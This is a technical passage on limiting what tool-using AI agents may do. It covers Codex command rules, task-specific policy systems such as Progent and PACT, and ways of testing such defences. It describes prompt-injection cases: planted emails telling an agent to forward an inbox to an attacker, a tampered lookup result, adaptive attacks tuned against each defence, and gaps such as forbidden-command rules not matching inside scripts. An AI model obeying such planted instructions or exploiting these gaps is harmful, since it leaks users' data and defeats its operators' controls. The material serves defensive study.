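Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compares a command's words instead of its whole text. One of the rules that OpenAI (2026) gives its own staff covers `kubectl`, a program for managing Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. Here is the rule with two test examples added:

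```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["kubectl", ["get", "describe", "logs"]],
    decision = "allow",
    match = ["kubectl get pods"],
    not_match = ["kubectl delete pod web-17"],
)
```

The command's first word must be `kubectl`, its second must be one of the three words in the inner list, and anything may follow. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex checks the examples when it loads the file, so someone who accidentally put `delete` in the pattern would find out before using the rule. Matching whole words also keeps a rule for `ls` from matching `lsof`.

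The rule still allows any later arguments. It doesn't limit which group of machines the agent may inspect, for example, so the agent could inspect production as well as staging. `kubectl get` can also display stored passwords if the developer's login permits it.

In Codex, `allow` lets a command run outside the sandbox without a prompt, so it grants more than it does in Claude Code. If the shop copied its `npm test` rule into Codex, the project's tests would run with the developer's full access. A command that works inside the sandbox usually doesn't need an `allow` rule. The other decisions are `prompt` and `forbidden`, and the strictest matching rule applies, as in Claude Code.

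Codex also splits commands more cautiously. It separates simple commands joined by operators such as `&&`, but it treats the whole script as one `bash` command if the text contains a variable, a wildcard, a redirect or a loop. A rule that allows `git add` then doesn't approve a script that contains it, but a rule that forbids `rm` doesn't match inside such a script either. Codex has to rely on its sandbox and approval settings for these scripts, whereas Claude Code looks for refused commands inside loops and other nested commands.

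Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it normally lets commands write only in the workspace and blocks network access. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen limits, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. These defaults are safer than Claude Code's, although an operator can configure Claude Code to be similarly strict.

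Other coding agents have no sandbox of their own. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven agents and found that building a sandbox takes thousands of lines of code. OpenCode, one of the larger agents, relies on command rules that take account of shell syntax. Pi, a smaller one, leaves out a sandbox on purpose because, according to its documentation, a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The same warning applies at least as strongly to command rules. An operator can instead run the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine, which also covers the file tools and local MCP servers that Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves out.

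## Setting limits from the user's task and from where a value came from

The limits described so far are the same for every task. That works for the shop's 200-dollar refund cap, but less well for email recipients, because the right recipient depends on the task. An operator can have software write tighter rules for each task, or restrict where a value may come from instead of listing the allowed values.

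### Why one fixed policy doesn't fit every task

Suppose the shop buys from 30 suppliers and its staff use the agent to write to them. Each message needs one supplier's address, but a fixed allow list has to contain all 30. When the agent asks the lamp maker about a late delivery, it is also allowed to email the other 29. The list also blocks the first message to any new supplier.

In general, let *N*<sub>i</sub> be the set of calls that task *i* needs. A fixed policy *P* lets all *n* tasks finish only if

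*N*<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ *N*<sub>n</sub> ⊆ *A(P)*.

During task *i*, the agent can then also make any call in *A(P)* \ *N*<sub>i</sub>. This surplus tends to be larger when the tasks are more varied.

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, compared fixed and task-specific policies on 20 tasks that involved files and email. With no policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. Under a fixed policy that blocked every change, it completed none, because every task required writing something. Under a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, it completed 12.2, but the policy didn't stop inappropriate actions such as following instructions in a planted message to forward mail. Their system, Conseca, writes a new policy for each task. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 tasks, and Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks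 in urgent emails. The study is small, but it suggests that a policy written for the task can be about as useful as a loose fixed one and much safer.

### How Progent drafts and changes a policy

Progent has a language model draft a policy before the agent starts work. The model picks the tools the task needs and restricts their arguments. Shi and colleagues give it only the user's request and the list of tools, so text planted in an email or web page can't affect the draft.

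Some tasks only reveal what they need along the way, so Progent can revise the policy after each tool call:

1. A model decides whether the call could have produced information that matters to the policy. It sees the request, the tools and the call, but not the result.
2. If the answer is yes, a model drafts a new policy, this time with the result in view.
3. The solver compares the new policy with the old one. Progent applies a narrowing at once and sends an expansion for approval.

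A person or a setting can approve expansions. An operator can refuse all of them, accept all of them, or automatically accept only those for certain tools. Planted text can mislead the model in step 2, but the comparison in step 3 doesn't depend on a model.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from alice@gmail.com says. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email by its sender and subject. The email is a to-do list that asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's account at Slack, a workplace chat service.

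| Agent's call | Result | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the email | The to-do list | Expansion: adds reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages, if the approver agrees |
| Look up the user's Slack details | The user's handle, `alice` | Narrowing: limits Slack messages to `alice`, automatically |
| Read the 20 latest emails | The emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | No change, unless the approver accepts an expansion |
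| Email the inbox to Eve | An error message, because no rule allows email | No change |
| Send the summary to `alice` on Slack | The message goes out | No change |

If the drafting model recognises the planted instruction, it leaves the policy unchanged. If it follows the instruction and proposes a rule for sending email, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it. The agent can still finish the summary in either case.

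### What Progent guarantees

Shi and colleagues call the guarantee monotonic confinement. Between one approval and the next, the successive policies satisfy

*A(P*<sub>0</sub>*)* ⊇ *A(P*<sub>1</sub>*)* ⊇ *A(P*<sub>2</sub>*)* ⊇ …

so the agent never gains a permission that nobody approved. This holds even if an attacker fully controls what the drafting model writes during the task.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the first policy was right, since the solver has no earlier policy to compare it with. If the request is vague or the model misreads it, the agent may start with permissions it doesn't need, and later updates may never remove them. Progent can prompt a person to review the first policy, but most of the configurations Shi and colleagues tested accept it automatically.

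Narrowing a policy can also be less safe than it sounds. In the Slack example, the approved expansion did not yet limit who could receive messages. If an attacker had changed the result of the Slack lookup to `eve`, Progent would have automatically limited messages to `eve`, because the previous policy already allowed that recipient. A careful approver would therefore allow the lookup first, and allow messages only once the handle was known.

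Few approvers are likely to be that careful, and how many decisions they face depends on the tasks. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. But *Trident* counted more than one approval request from Progent per attacked run on the same benchmark, and up to 3.29 on ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks in which part of the plan nearly always depends on what the agent reads. When the approver accepted everything, 7.0% to 41.8% of the attacks on ReplanInject succeeded, depending on the model. Between 5.8% and 11.9% succeeded without any approval request that showed the attacker's call, so even a perfectly alert approver would have missed them.

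The guarantee also does not cover harm done through permitted calls. In Shi and colleagues' example, an attacker tricks an agent into favouring one product among several valid options.

### Who writes the rule and who may widen it

Several other systems derive limits from the user's request. They differ mainly in how much information the rule writer receives. More information allows the rules to fit the task more closely, but it also gives an attacker more ways to influence the rules.

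| System | Who writes the rules | What the writer sees | Who may widen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, before and during the task | The request and the tools, then also tool results | An approver, which may be a person or a setting |
| Conseca | A model, once | The request, tool documentation and context the developer trusts | Nobody, though the agent can ask the user to confirm a refused action |
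| DRIFT | A model, before the task | The request | A second model, or the user if that model objects |
| ToolFence | A model, before the task | The request and tool schemas the operator has reviewed | A separate reviewing model or the trusted host program |
| Trident | A model, before the agent reads any untrusted data | The request, the administrator's root policy and the tools | The user, within the root policy |

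Conseca's developer decides what counts as trusted context. In the prototype, this included email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of emails. These details help the model write a narrow rule, such as one that permits `myteam@work.com` instead of every address at the company. But because the policy never changes, it can't account for what a request such as "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email" will require.

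Each Conseca rule comes with a written reason so that a person can check the rule. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the written reason is that recipients must be in the list of work users, but the rule only checks for an address at `work.com`. A reviewer has to read the rule as well, because the reason alone makes the permission seem narrower than it is.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write out the expected sequence of calls and a checklist for the arguments of each. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, requiring the agent to keep to this plan cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 30.7% to 2.1%. But the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 63.6% to 43.2%, and completion dropped sharply for tasks that needed three or more calls.

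DRIFT therefore permits some departures from the plan. Unplanned calls that only read data go ahead, while a second model checks whether an unplanned write or outside action matches the user's intent. This raised task completion to 58.5%, but also raised attack success to 5.4%. Adding a filter that removes planted instructions from tool results cut attack success to 1.4%, with little effect on task completion.

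ToolFence writes what Li and colleagues call a task-scoped contract. For each permitted tool, the contract treats an argument in one of three ways:

- An attested argument must equal an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record.
- A derived argument must come from a named field in the output of a named tool during the current session.
- A free argument can take any value.

When Li and colleagues switched off the reviewing model that can add missing calls to the contract, attack success hardly changed. But the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% for an agent with no defence. A contract that can't be extended may therefore be worse for the user than no contract. Li and colleagues also found that an attacker could mislead the reviewing model by spreading instructions across several records, so that a harmful action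 looked like a necessary step and the model granted too broad a permission.

Trident gets some of the same flexibility without having a model write rules in response to what the agent reads. The administrator prepares templates, each with a blank. In the template for paying the caterer's invoice, the blank is the account *θ*, which must come from the record of a vendor on file. The policy-writing model selects the template before the agent opens the invoice. After the agent looks up the vendor, trusted code fills in the account number. The invoice can influence which vendor the agent looks up, but it can't introduce a new account. If the agent needs to make a call that no template covers, the user can approve that exact call or ask for a new rule. The program checks the new rule against the root policy, and then the user must confirm it.

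All five systems trust the user's request, which is a problem for the shop because its customers are strangers. If a customer writes "refund order A-1042 in full and send me your supplier list", a model that drafts rules from the request may write rules that permit both. Task-derived rules are still useful in customer chats. A policy drafted from a question about a delivery would not need to allow refunds, so it would block the unrequested 150-dollar refund that no fixed limit could catch. But the shop should use such rules only to tighten its fixed limits, by allowing a call only if both policies permit it. In staff sessions, the shop can trust the request more.

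### Naming a source instead of a value

A task's rules can't always name the right value in advance. Liao and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a project's owner in a shared workspace and send that person a report. Nobody knows the address when the task starts, so their system, TraceGrant, leaves a slot for the recipient and records which source may fill it. The workspace lookup can supply the address, but it can't add another tool, raise the number of messages or change which file the agent sends. ToolFence's derived arguments and Trident's templates use the same idea.

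PACT, the monitor from Fan and colleagues, applies it to every argument of every call. Suppose a staff member asks the agent to summarise the courier's web page about holiday closures and email the summary to Sam, a colleague. The web page has to supply the body of the email, but it shouldn't be able to supply the recipient.

To enforce this, PACT attaches a tag to each value *v*. The tag has three parts:

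- *O(v)*, the set of sources that contributed to the value;
- *τ(v)*, its level of trust;
- *B(v)*, any outstanding obligations, which are conditions that someone or something must still meet before the agent may use the value.

There are four levels of trust:

TRUSTED > USER > TOOL_OUTPUT > EXTERNAL.

Constants set by the agent's own program have the level TRUSTED, and anything the user typed has the level USER. Structured results from internal tools are TOOL_OUTPUT, and web pages, emails and retrieved files are EXTERNAL.

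The operator's contract for each argument sets a minimum level of trust *τ*<sub>min</sub>, a set of forbidden origins *F* and a set of required obligations *R*. Before the call runs, PACT checks that each argument's value meets three conditions:

- *τ(v)* ≥ *τ*<sub>min</sub>;
- *O(v)* ∩ *F* = ∅;
- *B(v)* ∪ *R* ⊆ *Discharged*, the set of obligations already met.

An email's recipient must have at least the level USER, while the body can be EXTERNAL. The shop could also forbid recipients taken from web pages and require a staff member to confirm any address it hasn't used before.

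When the agent combines two values, PACT merges their tags:

merge(⟨*O*<sub>1</sub>, *τ*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>1</sub>⟩, ⟨*O*<sub>2</sub>, *τ*<sub>2</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>⟩) = ⟨*O*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *O*<sub>2</sub>, min(*τ*<sub>1</sub>, *τ*<sub>2</sub>), *B*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *B*<sub>2</sub>⟩.

When two values are combined, the result keeps every source and obligation from both and takes the lower of their trust levels. If the staff member dictates a greeting and the agent adds the summary, the whole text becomes EXTERNAL, with the user and the web page as its sources. The agent can still use the text as the body of an email, but it can't take a recipient from it.

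Keeping the full list of a value's origins prevents text from escaping a restriction by passing through another tool. Suppose the agent sends text from a web page to an internal tool that reformats it. The tool's output may have the trust level TOOL_OUTPUT, which is higher than EXTERNAL, but its origins still include the web page, so a ban on values from web pages still applies. When Fan and colleagues switched off the tracking of origins across steps in a controlled test, task completion stayed at 100%, but the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%.

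An operator can make exceptions by having a trusted procedure certify that a value is acceptable even though it failed a check. The certificate applies only to that check and to certain kinds of argument, and it doesn't change the value's origins.

### Why one decision about the whole call isn't enough

A simpler monitor could look at the least trusted value in a call and then allow or block the whole call. Fan and colleagues prove that any such monitor must get one of two cases wrong. With the shop's email tool, the argument goes as follows:

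1. In the wanted call, the recipient comes from the staff member and the body from a web page.
2. In the attack, both the recipient and the body come from the web page.
3. The lowest trust level is EXTERNAL in both calls, since min(USER, EXTERNAL) = min(EXTERNAL, EXTERNAL) = EXTERNAL.
4. The monitor uses only the tool and this lowest level, so it must make the same decision both times.
5. If it blocks the calls, Sam never gets the summary. If it allows them, the attacker gets an email.

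PACT avoids the problem because it compares the recipient with one requirement and the body with another.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to monitors that ignore which argument a value fills. Fan and colleagues say that the earlier systems CaMeL and FIDES judge each call as a whole in this way, but other descriptions of those systems make that doubtful.

In CaMeL, a model writes a program from the user's request before reading any outside data. A special interpreter runs the program, and a second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from untrusted text. According to Li and colleagues, CaMeL tags individual data values with where they came from and who may read them. A policy that reads these tags could check a message's recipient separately from its body.

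*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which also labels data for trust and confidentiality. If a tool's result would lower the trust level of everything the planning model has read, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. Before a call runs, FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and its label, so each argument has its own label.

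Labels for confidentiality can list the people who may read a piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

*readers(v*<sub>1</sub> *and v*<sub>2</sub>*)* = *readers(v*<sub>1</sub>*)* ∩ *readers(v*<sub>2</sub>*)*.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a policy called permitted flow, which allows a call to send data out only if every recipient may read the data. For example, if Sam and Ana may see the staff rota, and Ana and Chloe may see the suppliers' prices, a summary of both may go only to Ana. To apply this policy, a monitor has to tell the recipients apart from the content.

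Permitted flow also covers a risk that PACT's origin rules do not. If a staff member names a supplier as the recipient of an email and the agent puts another customer's details in the body, both values come from acceptable sources. A check on who may read each value would stop the email because the supplier is not allowed to see those details.

### How PACT performed

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios, in which the researchers supplied the correct origin of every value. The published counts correspond to nine legitimate calls and eight attacks. PACT got all 17 right. Their version of CaMeL stopped every attack but also blocked six of the legitimate calls, and their version of FIDES blocked three legitimate calls and missed five attacks. These results show that the rule works when the origins are right, but the test didn't measure how often software would identify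 them correctly.

The larger test used AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks, 27 planted attacks and five models. Here PACT had to work out the roles and origins itself.

| Model | Attacks resisted with no defence | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed with their CaMeL | Tasks completed with PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 25 of 27 | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 24 of 27 | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
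| Qwen-max | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26 of 27 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 of 27 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

According to the paper's results table, PACT and CaMeL both stopped all 27 attacks on every model, and PACT completed 7 to 16 percentage points more of the tasks than CaMeL. However, the paper's text gives PACT's security on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus as 96.3%, which would mean one attack got through on each. A separate table also lists 96.3%, alongside the same 18.6% task completion that PACT had on Qwen-turbo. If 96.3% is right, the two systems were equally secure on only three of the five models, and on those PACT completed 8 to 16 points more of the tasks.

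The test provides better evidence about task completion than about security. The undefended agents already resisted 89% to 96% of the attacks, so even a perfect defence could stop at most three more on each model. Even if none of the 27 attacks succeeds, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 12%, based on the kind of 95% confidence interval that Fan and colleagues report. On Qwen-plus, the defence lowered the task completion rate by about 15 percentage points.

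The comparison with the older systems may also be unreliable, because on all five models Fan and colleagues' version of FIDES did no better against attacks than no defence. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and *Trident*, which used the public code, found that at most 0.1% succeeded. The public version of CaMeL completed 42% and 46% of the tasks in *Trident*'s tests, well above the figures in the table, although those tests used the stronger models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. PACT's advantage over CaMeL may therefore be smaller than it appears.

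PACT's main practical weakness is that it often has to guess where a value came from. An ordinary agent's model reads everything in one stream and writes each argument without recording its sources. PACT first looks for an exact match with something the user typed or a tool returned, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value, and finally queries another model. On 20 real MCP tools, it identified the right origin 77.4% of the time. It treats doubtful values in dangerous arguments as untrusted, so many of its mistakes only block legitimate calls. The most serious error is giving a tool's output too much trust, which can let an attacker's value pass as safe.

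When FIDES and Trident hide a value from the planning model, the model passes on a name for the value and trusted code looks up the label, so neither system has to guess the value's origin. An operator could design a new agent this way. PACT is easier to add to an existing agent, but its guarantee depends on how accurately it guesses where values came from.

### When an acceptable source supplies a harmful value

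A rule on origin can't catch a wrong value that comes from an acceptable source. Li and colleagues found five harmful calls that passed all of ToolFence's checks in a test with 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord". The number passed the origin check because it came from the user.

An attacker may also be able to influence which trusted value the agent picks. Suppose a staff member asks the agent to reply to whoever sent the message about a broken kiln. The mail server records each sender's address correctly, but the agent finds the message by searching the text, so anyone who writes "broken kiln" in an email could become the recipient. Trident therefore treats the sender's address as untrusted when message content determined the search result.

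For many of the shop's arguments, the operator can avoid these difficulties by allowing only one source. In customer chats, the customer's login already supplies the recipient of every email, so the agent program doesn't have to infer the address's origin. In staff sessions, the agent has to choose among recipients, and the shop could accept an address only if the staff member typed it or it comes from the directory that only staff can edit. The agent program can check both conditions with an exact comparison, without asking a model to trace the address.

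## Testing the rules and measuring what they cost

The shop now has limits at its gateway, in the refund server, on its database role and in the agent program. A mistake in any of them could let a harmful call through or stop a customer from getting money the shop owes them. Some mistakes only show up when somebody tries a call, so the operator should test each rule separately, then replay real calls, and finally test the whole agent under attack.

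### Changing one value at a time

A good test starts with a call that should run and changes one value. Suppose the shop tests its refund cap by asking for 201 dollars on an order that doesn't exist. The refund server refuses because it can't find the order, so the test passes even if nobody installed the cap. It therefore helps to record both the expected decision and the rule that should refuse the call, as the test cases in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) do.

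| What the test changes | Should run | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit of `amount` | 1 | 0 and −1 |
| Upper limit of `amount` | 200 | 201 |
| Type of `amount` | The number 40 | The text "1000" |
| Missing argument | A refund with every argument | A refund without `amount` |
| Spelling of `environment` | "staging" | "prod" and "Production" |
| Number of recipients | The courier's address | The courier's address and a second one |
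| Owner of the order | The customer's own order | Another customer's order |

The text "1000" is a useful test because some programs compare text alphabetically, which puts "1000" before "200". Lists need a test too. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) describe IntentFlow, a system that checks dangerous arguments against the user's request. When they audited its decisions, they found that it had compared a whole list as one piece of text, so a list with an attacker's address added at the end could pass.

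*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes measuring the share of limits on a tool's arguments that tests reach. If the shop's tools have eight such limits and its tests use values close to six of them, the coverage is 75%. But a test at 200 dollars is enough to count the 200-dollar upper limit as covered. That test can't show whether 201 dollars would go through, so the shop needs a test on each side of the limit.

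The operator should also try to get each forbidden result with other tools. For example, if exports may not include dates of birth, the operator should check whether the agent can read them with `run_query` and send them with `send_email`.

When the gateway and the refund server enforce the same limit, the operator can use differential testing, which means sending the same call to both and comparing the answers. The operator has to send the refund server its own copy, because the gateway would otherwise block a bad call before it got there. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the test can find errors even if nobody has written down the right answer.

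### Checking what changed

A refusal message doesn't prove that nothing happened, because a badly written refund tool might pay the money, fail while updating the order and then return an error. So the tests should run on a copy of the shop's systems and compare the payments, the order and the customer's daily total before and after each call. A refused refund should leave all three unchanged, and a permitted one should produce exactly one payment. *KedgeFlow* (2026) counts changes in this way. In one of its tests, 32 simultaneous copies of a request reached the gateway, and the target system made the change once.

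Looking only at the calls can also make a working rule appear to fail. The AgentDojo benchmark includes an attack that adds an outsider to a Slack workspace. AgentDojo counts the attack as successful if the agent attempts the call, even when a rule blocks it. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into rules for tool calls, scored 10.5% attack success on the Slack tasks for this reason. Its rules had blocked every malicious call in all eleven supposed successes. Shi and colleagues found the same problem when they tested Progent, and they corrected those results by hand.

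### Replaying old calls before enforcement

To see how often a new rule would get in the way of ordinary work, the shop can take a few weeks of logged calls and work out which ones the rule would have refused. Invented tests can't show this. If the rule depends on a running total, the shop has to check the calls in their original order.

*TACT-Bench* (2026) replayed 116 tool calls that complied with its policy, and its rules blocked none of them. However, the rules checked only 27 of those calls, so the other 89 provided no evidence about mistaken blocks. The shop should likewise count only the calls that a rule checks.

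The next step is to run the rule on live calls and record its decisions without enforcing them. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a trial for a monitor that looks for fabricated text in an agent's output. On its first day, the monitor raised a false alarm about star ratings, which were repetitive for a legitimate reason. The alarm would have recurred daily, but the developers corrected the rule that same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without another alarm.

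Neither method shows what the agent would have done after a refusal. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) estimates attack success from logged runs, so it has to assume that an agent whose call is withheld doesn't find another way. A real agent might split a refund in two or switch to another tool, so the shop still needs some tests in which the agent can react.

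### When half the blocks are mistakes

Suppose the shop replays 10,000 calls, and staff judge that 100 of them were violations. The new rule gives these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate calls | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The false-block rate is the share of legitimate calls that the rule blocks, which is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. But 99 of the rule's 194 blocks, or 51%, are mistakes, because there are 99 times as many legitimate calls as violations.

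In general, let *v* be the share of calls that are violations, *d* the share of violations that the rule blocks and *f* the false-block rate. The share of blocks that are mistakes is

*f*(1 − *v*) / (*f*(1 − *v*) + *dv*).

If only 10 of the 10,000 calls were violations, about 91% of the calls the rule blocked would be legitimate. This measure therefore makes the same rule look worse when the agent commits fewer violations.

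Wrongly blocking 1% of legitimate calls can also be more noticeable to users than the figure suggests. If these mistakes were independent, a task that needs 20 calls would have an 18% chance of hitting at least one. In practice, they tend to affect the same people. The shop's refund cap blocks every customer who is owed 350 dollars, however often they ask, and never one who is owed 40. The operator should therefore check which legitimate calls a rule blocks as well as how many.

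If every block becomes a request for approval, staff get 194 requests and should accept about half of them, the 99 that the rule blocked by mistake. They may start accepting nearly all of them, as Claude Code's users did before auto mode. If staff accepted 93% without distinguishing good calls from bad, about 88 of the 95 violations that the rule caught would go through anyway. If the rule made only 10 mistaken blocks instead of 99, those would be less than a tenth of the requests, and staff would have more reason to check each request carefully.

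The measured rate of wrongly blocked tasks depends heavily on which legitimate tasks the tester chooses. IntentFlow blocked none of 200 ordinary tasks that Ameur and colleagues had paired with attacks, but it blocked 4 of 50 that they had designed to be difficult. In a separate test on web addresses, it blocked 16 of 30 legitimate requests. When it asked the user about unclear cases instead, 28 of the 30 went through, but the test assumed that the user always answered correctly.

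### How Progent scored

Shi and colleagues' evaluation of Progent, one of the most detailed, uses two benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work, with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. Both measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

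With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed close to that of the undefended agent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of useful ones. Rules written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced attack success to zero.

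Shi and colleagues also compared four ways of handling changes to the policy on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first policy | Not used | Not used | 2.5% |
| Refuse every expansion | Applied | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Accept every expansion | Applied | Accepted | 1.0% |
| Review by a person | Applied | The person decides | 0% |

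The first policy alone prevented most attacks. Updating it helped even when Progent accepted every expansion, presumably because 94% of updates narrowed the policy. Accepting expansions also let the agent complete more tasks than under the fixed policy. The 0% result assumes a careful reviewer who also checks the first policy, never leaves the recipient of a payment open and rejects malicious addresses.

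Progent accepted every expansion of permissions in the runs that produced the headline figures of 1.0% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, and it tests that case fairly. But Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, and in these runs all growth was approved in advance. The results mainly show how rarely planted text misled the model that wrote the policies. The runs that refused every expansion test the guarantee better.

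One of the other defences in the comparison works at the level of whole tools. Before the agent starts, a model picks the tools it thinks the task needs and removes the rest. Shi and colleagues report that this filter let more attacks through than Progent and cost more completed tasks. Li and colleagues measured the same filter on a newer model, Qwen3-max:

| Defence on AgentDojo | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
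|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| Tool filter | 48.3% | 1.5% |
| ToolFence, which also checks arguments | 64.3% | 0.0% |

The filter's main drawback was lost work. It stopped nearly as many attacks as ToolFence, partly because of the benchmark. Li and colleagues sorted its combinations of task and attack into 524 in which the attacker needs a different tool and 85 in which the attacker uses the expected tool with a different argument. Only the second group, about 14% of the combinations, tests what argument rules are for. A shop whose main worry is a refund to the wrong person should look at the results for those 85 separately.

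### Newer models and attacks aimed at the defence

Attack success depends on the agent as well as the rules. *Trident* ran 909 attacks from AgentDojo on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any defence, and none succeeded. The attack success rate was also 0% with Progent on that model, but a policy that allowed every call would have had the same result. A low attack success rate on a newer model may therefore not show whether the rules work.

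*Trident* found that, with GPT-4.1, Progent cut attack success from 34.1% to 4.6% on AgentDojo. On ReplanInject, whose tasks are harder and depend more on what the agent reads, Progent cut it only from 68.1% to 33.1%. Every expansion was accepted in both tests. Results for an agent that carries out requests found in emails are likely to be closer to those on ReplanInject.

Most benchmark attacks were also not written to defeat a particular defence. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks designed to trick Progent's policy writer, and reported only a marginal increase in successful attacks. *Trident* used AgentVigil, a program that repeatedly rewrites attack texts and keeps those that work, and tuned it against each defence. AgentVigil's attacks succeeded against Progent in 29.3% of runs, which was no better than the ordinary attacks. Another attack presented the attacker's value as a correction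 to the user's request. It was designed for use against Trident, but succeeded against Progent in 42.6% of runs, about four times its success rate against Trident.

*Trident* left out the latest models because they resist the kinds of attack in these benchmarks, and it ran the tuned attacks only on GPT-4.1. These figures are therefore more useful for comparing the defences than for estimating how often an attack would succeed against an agent released in late 2026.

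A rule can also fail on a kind of mistake that the benchmark leaves out. Ameur and colleagues wrote a simplified version of Progent's rules that allowed addresses from approved domains. This version blocked 19 of 20 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, but it allowed 39 of 50 calls in which the wrong value came from a trusted source, such as the legal team's address when the user had asked for their manager's. It has no model to write task policies, so the real Progent might do better.

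### Harmful calls that nobody tried

If a rule permits a disastrous call but the agent never proposes it, the test records a success. Zhou and Zhang argue that benchmarks should also measure the unauthorized effects that a defence permits. They propose listing what the agent may do in each task, then counting blocked attempts, violations that went through and legitimate plans that the defence rejected. They also want tests to introduce timeouts, simultaneous requests and withdrawn permissions, which may never occur in an ordinary run.

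*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had already introduced a test for calls that a defence would permit but nobody tries. The test follows the correct solution to each AgentDojo task up to some point, then checks whether the defence would allow calls that the task doesn't need, such as calls with a missing argument, a value of the wrong type or somebody else's account. The 97 tasks produced 10,471 checks, including some for calls that the task does need.

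In one task, the agent has to raise a monthly rent payment to 1,200 dollars. The table shows which amounts each defence allowed when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the defence's policy or made its decisions. Permission Assistant is a model that predicts whether the user would approve a tool call.

| Defence | 1,200 | "12000.0" as text | 0 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
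| AC4A | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Permission Assistant | Allowed | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Allowed | Not tested | Refused | Refused |
| CaMeL | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Progent and AC4A would get full marks here in an ordinary benchmark run if the agent proposed the right amount. CaMeL permitted nothing harmful, but the agent couldn't have completed the task.

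Sharma and colleagues combine the answers into a score called over-privilege leakage. Each unnecessary call *c* has a weight *w(c)*, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is

(sum of *w(c)* over the unnecessary calls that the defence allows) / (sum of *w(c)* over all the unnecessary calls).

Suppose the shop tests nine unneeded lookups, each with a weight of 1, and one email that sends customer data to an outsider, with a weight of 27. A policy that blocks the lookups but allows the email scores 27/36, or 75%. A policy that blocks the email but allows the lookups scores 9/36, or 25%, even though it allows nine times as many unneeded calls.

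This score can't be predicted from the usual ones. Two of the defences differed by less than one percentage point in leakage but by 37 points in the share of tasks completed. The standard is strict, since even checking an account balance counts against a defence if the task doesn't need it. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on how Sharma and colleagues built the tests.

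### What no failures in 27 trials can show

Small tests can make a defence look safer than it is. Suppose it stops all 27 attacks in a test, as PACT did in some of its runs. If each attack has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)<sup>27</sup>. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

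(1 − *p*)<sup>27</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/27</sup> ≈ 10.5%.

A defence that fails about once in ten attacks could therefore pass the test by luck. The figure of about 12% given for PACT comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly stricter. To lower the upper limit to 1%, the defence would have to stop 299 independent attacks in a row.

The number of attacks can also overstate the size of the test. Ameur and colleagues attacked a live agent 110 times, but the agent proposed a corrupted call only 17 times. IntentFlow blocked all 17, but by the same calculation its true failure rate on such calls could be as high as 16%.

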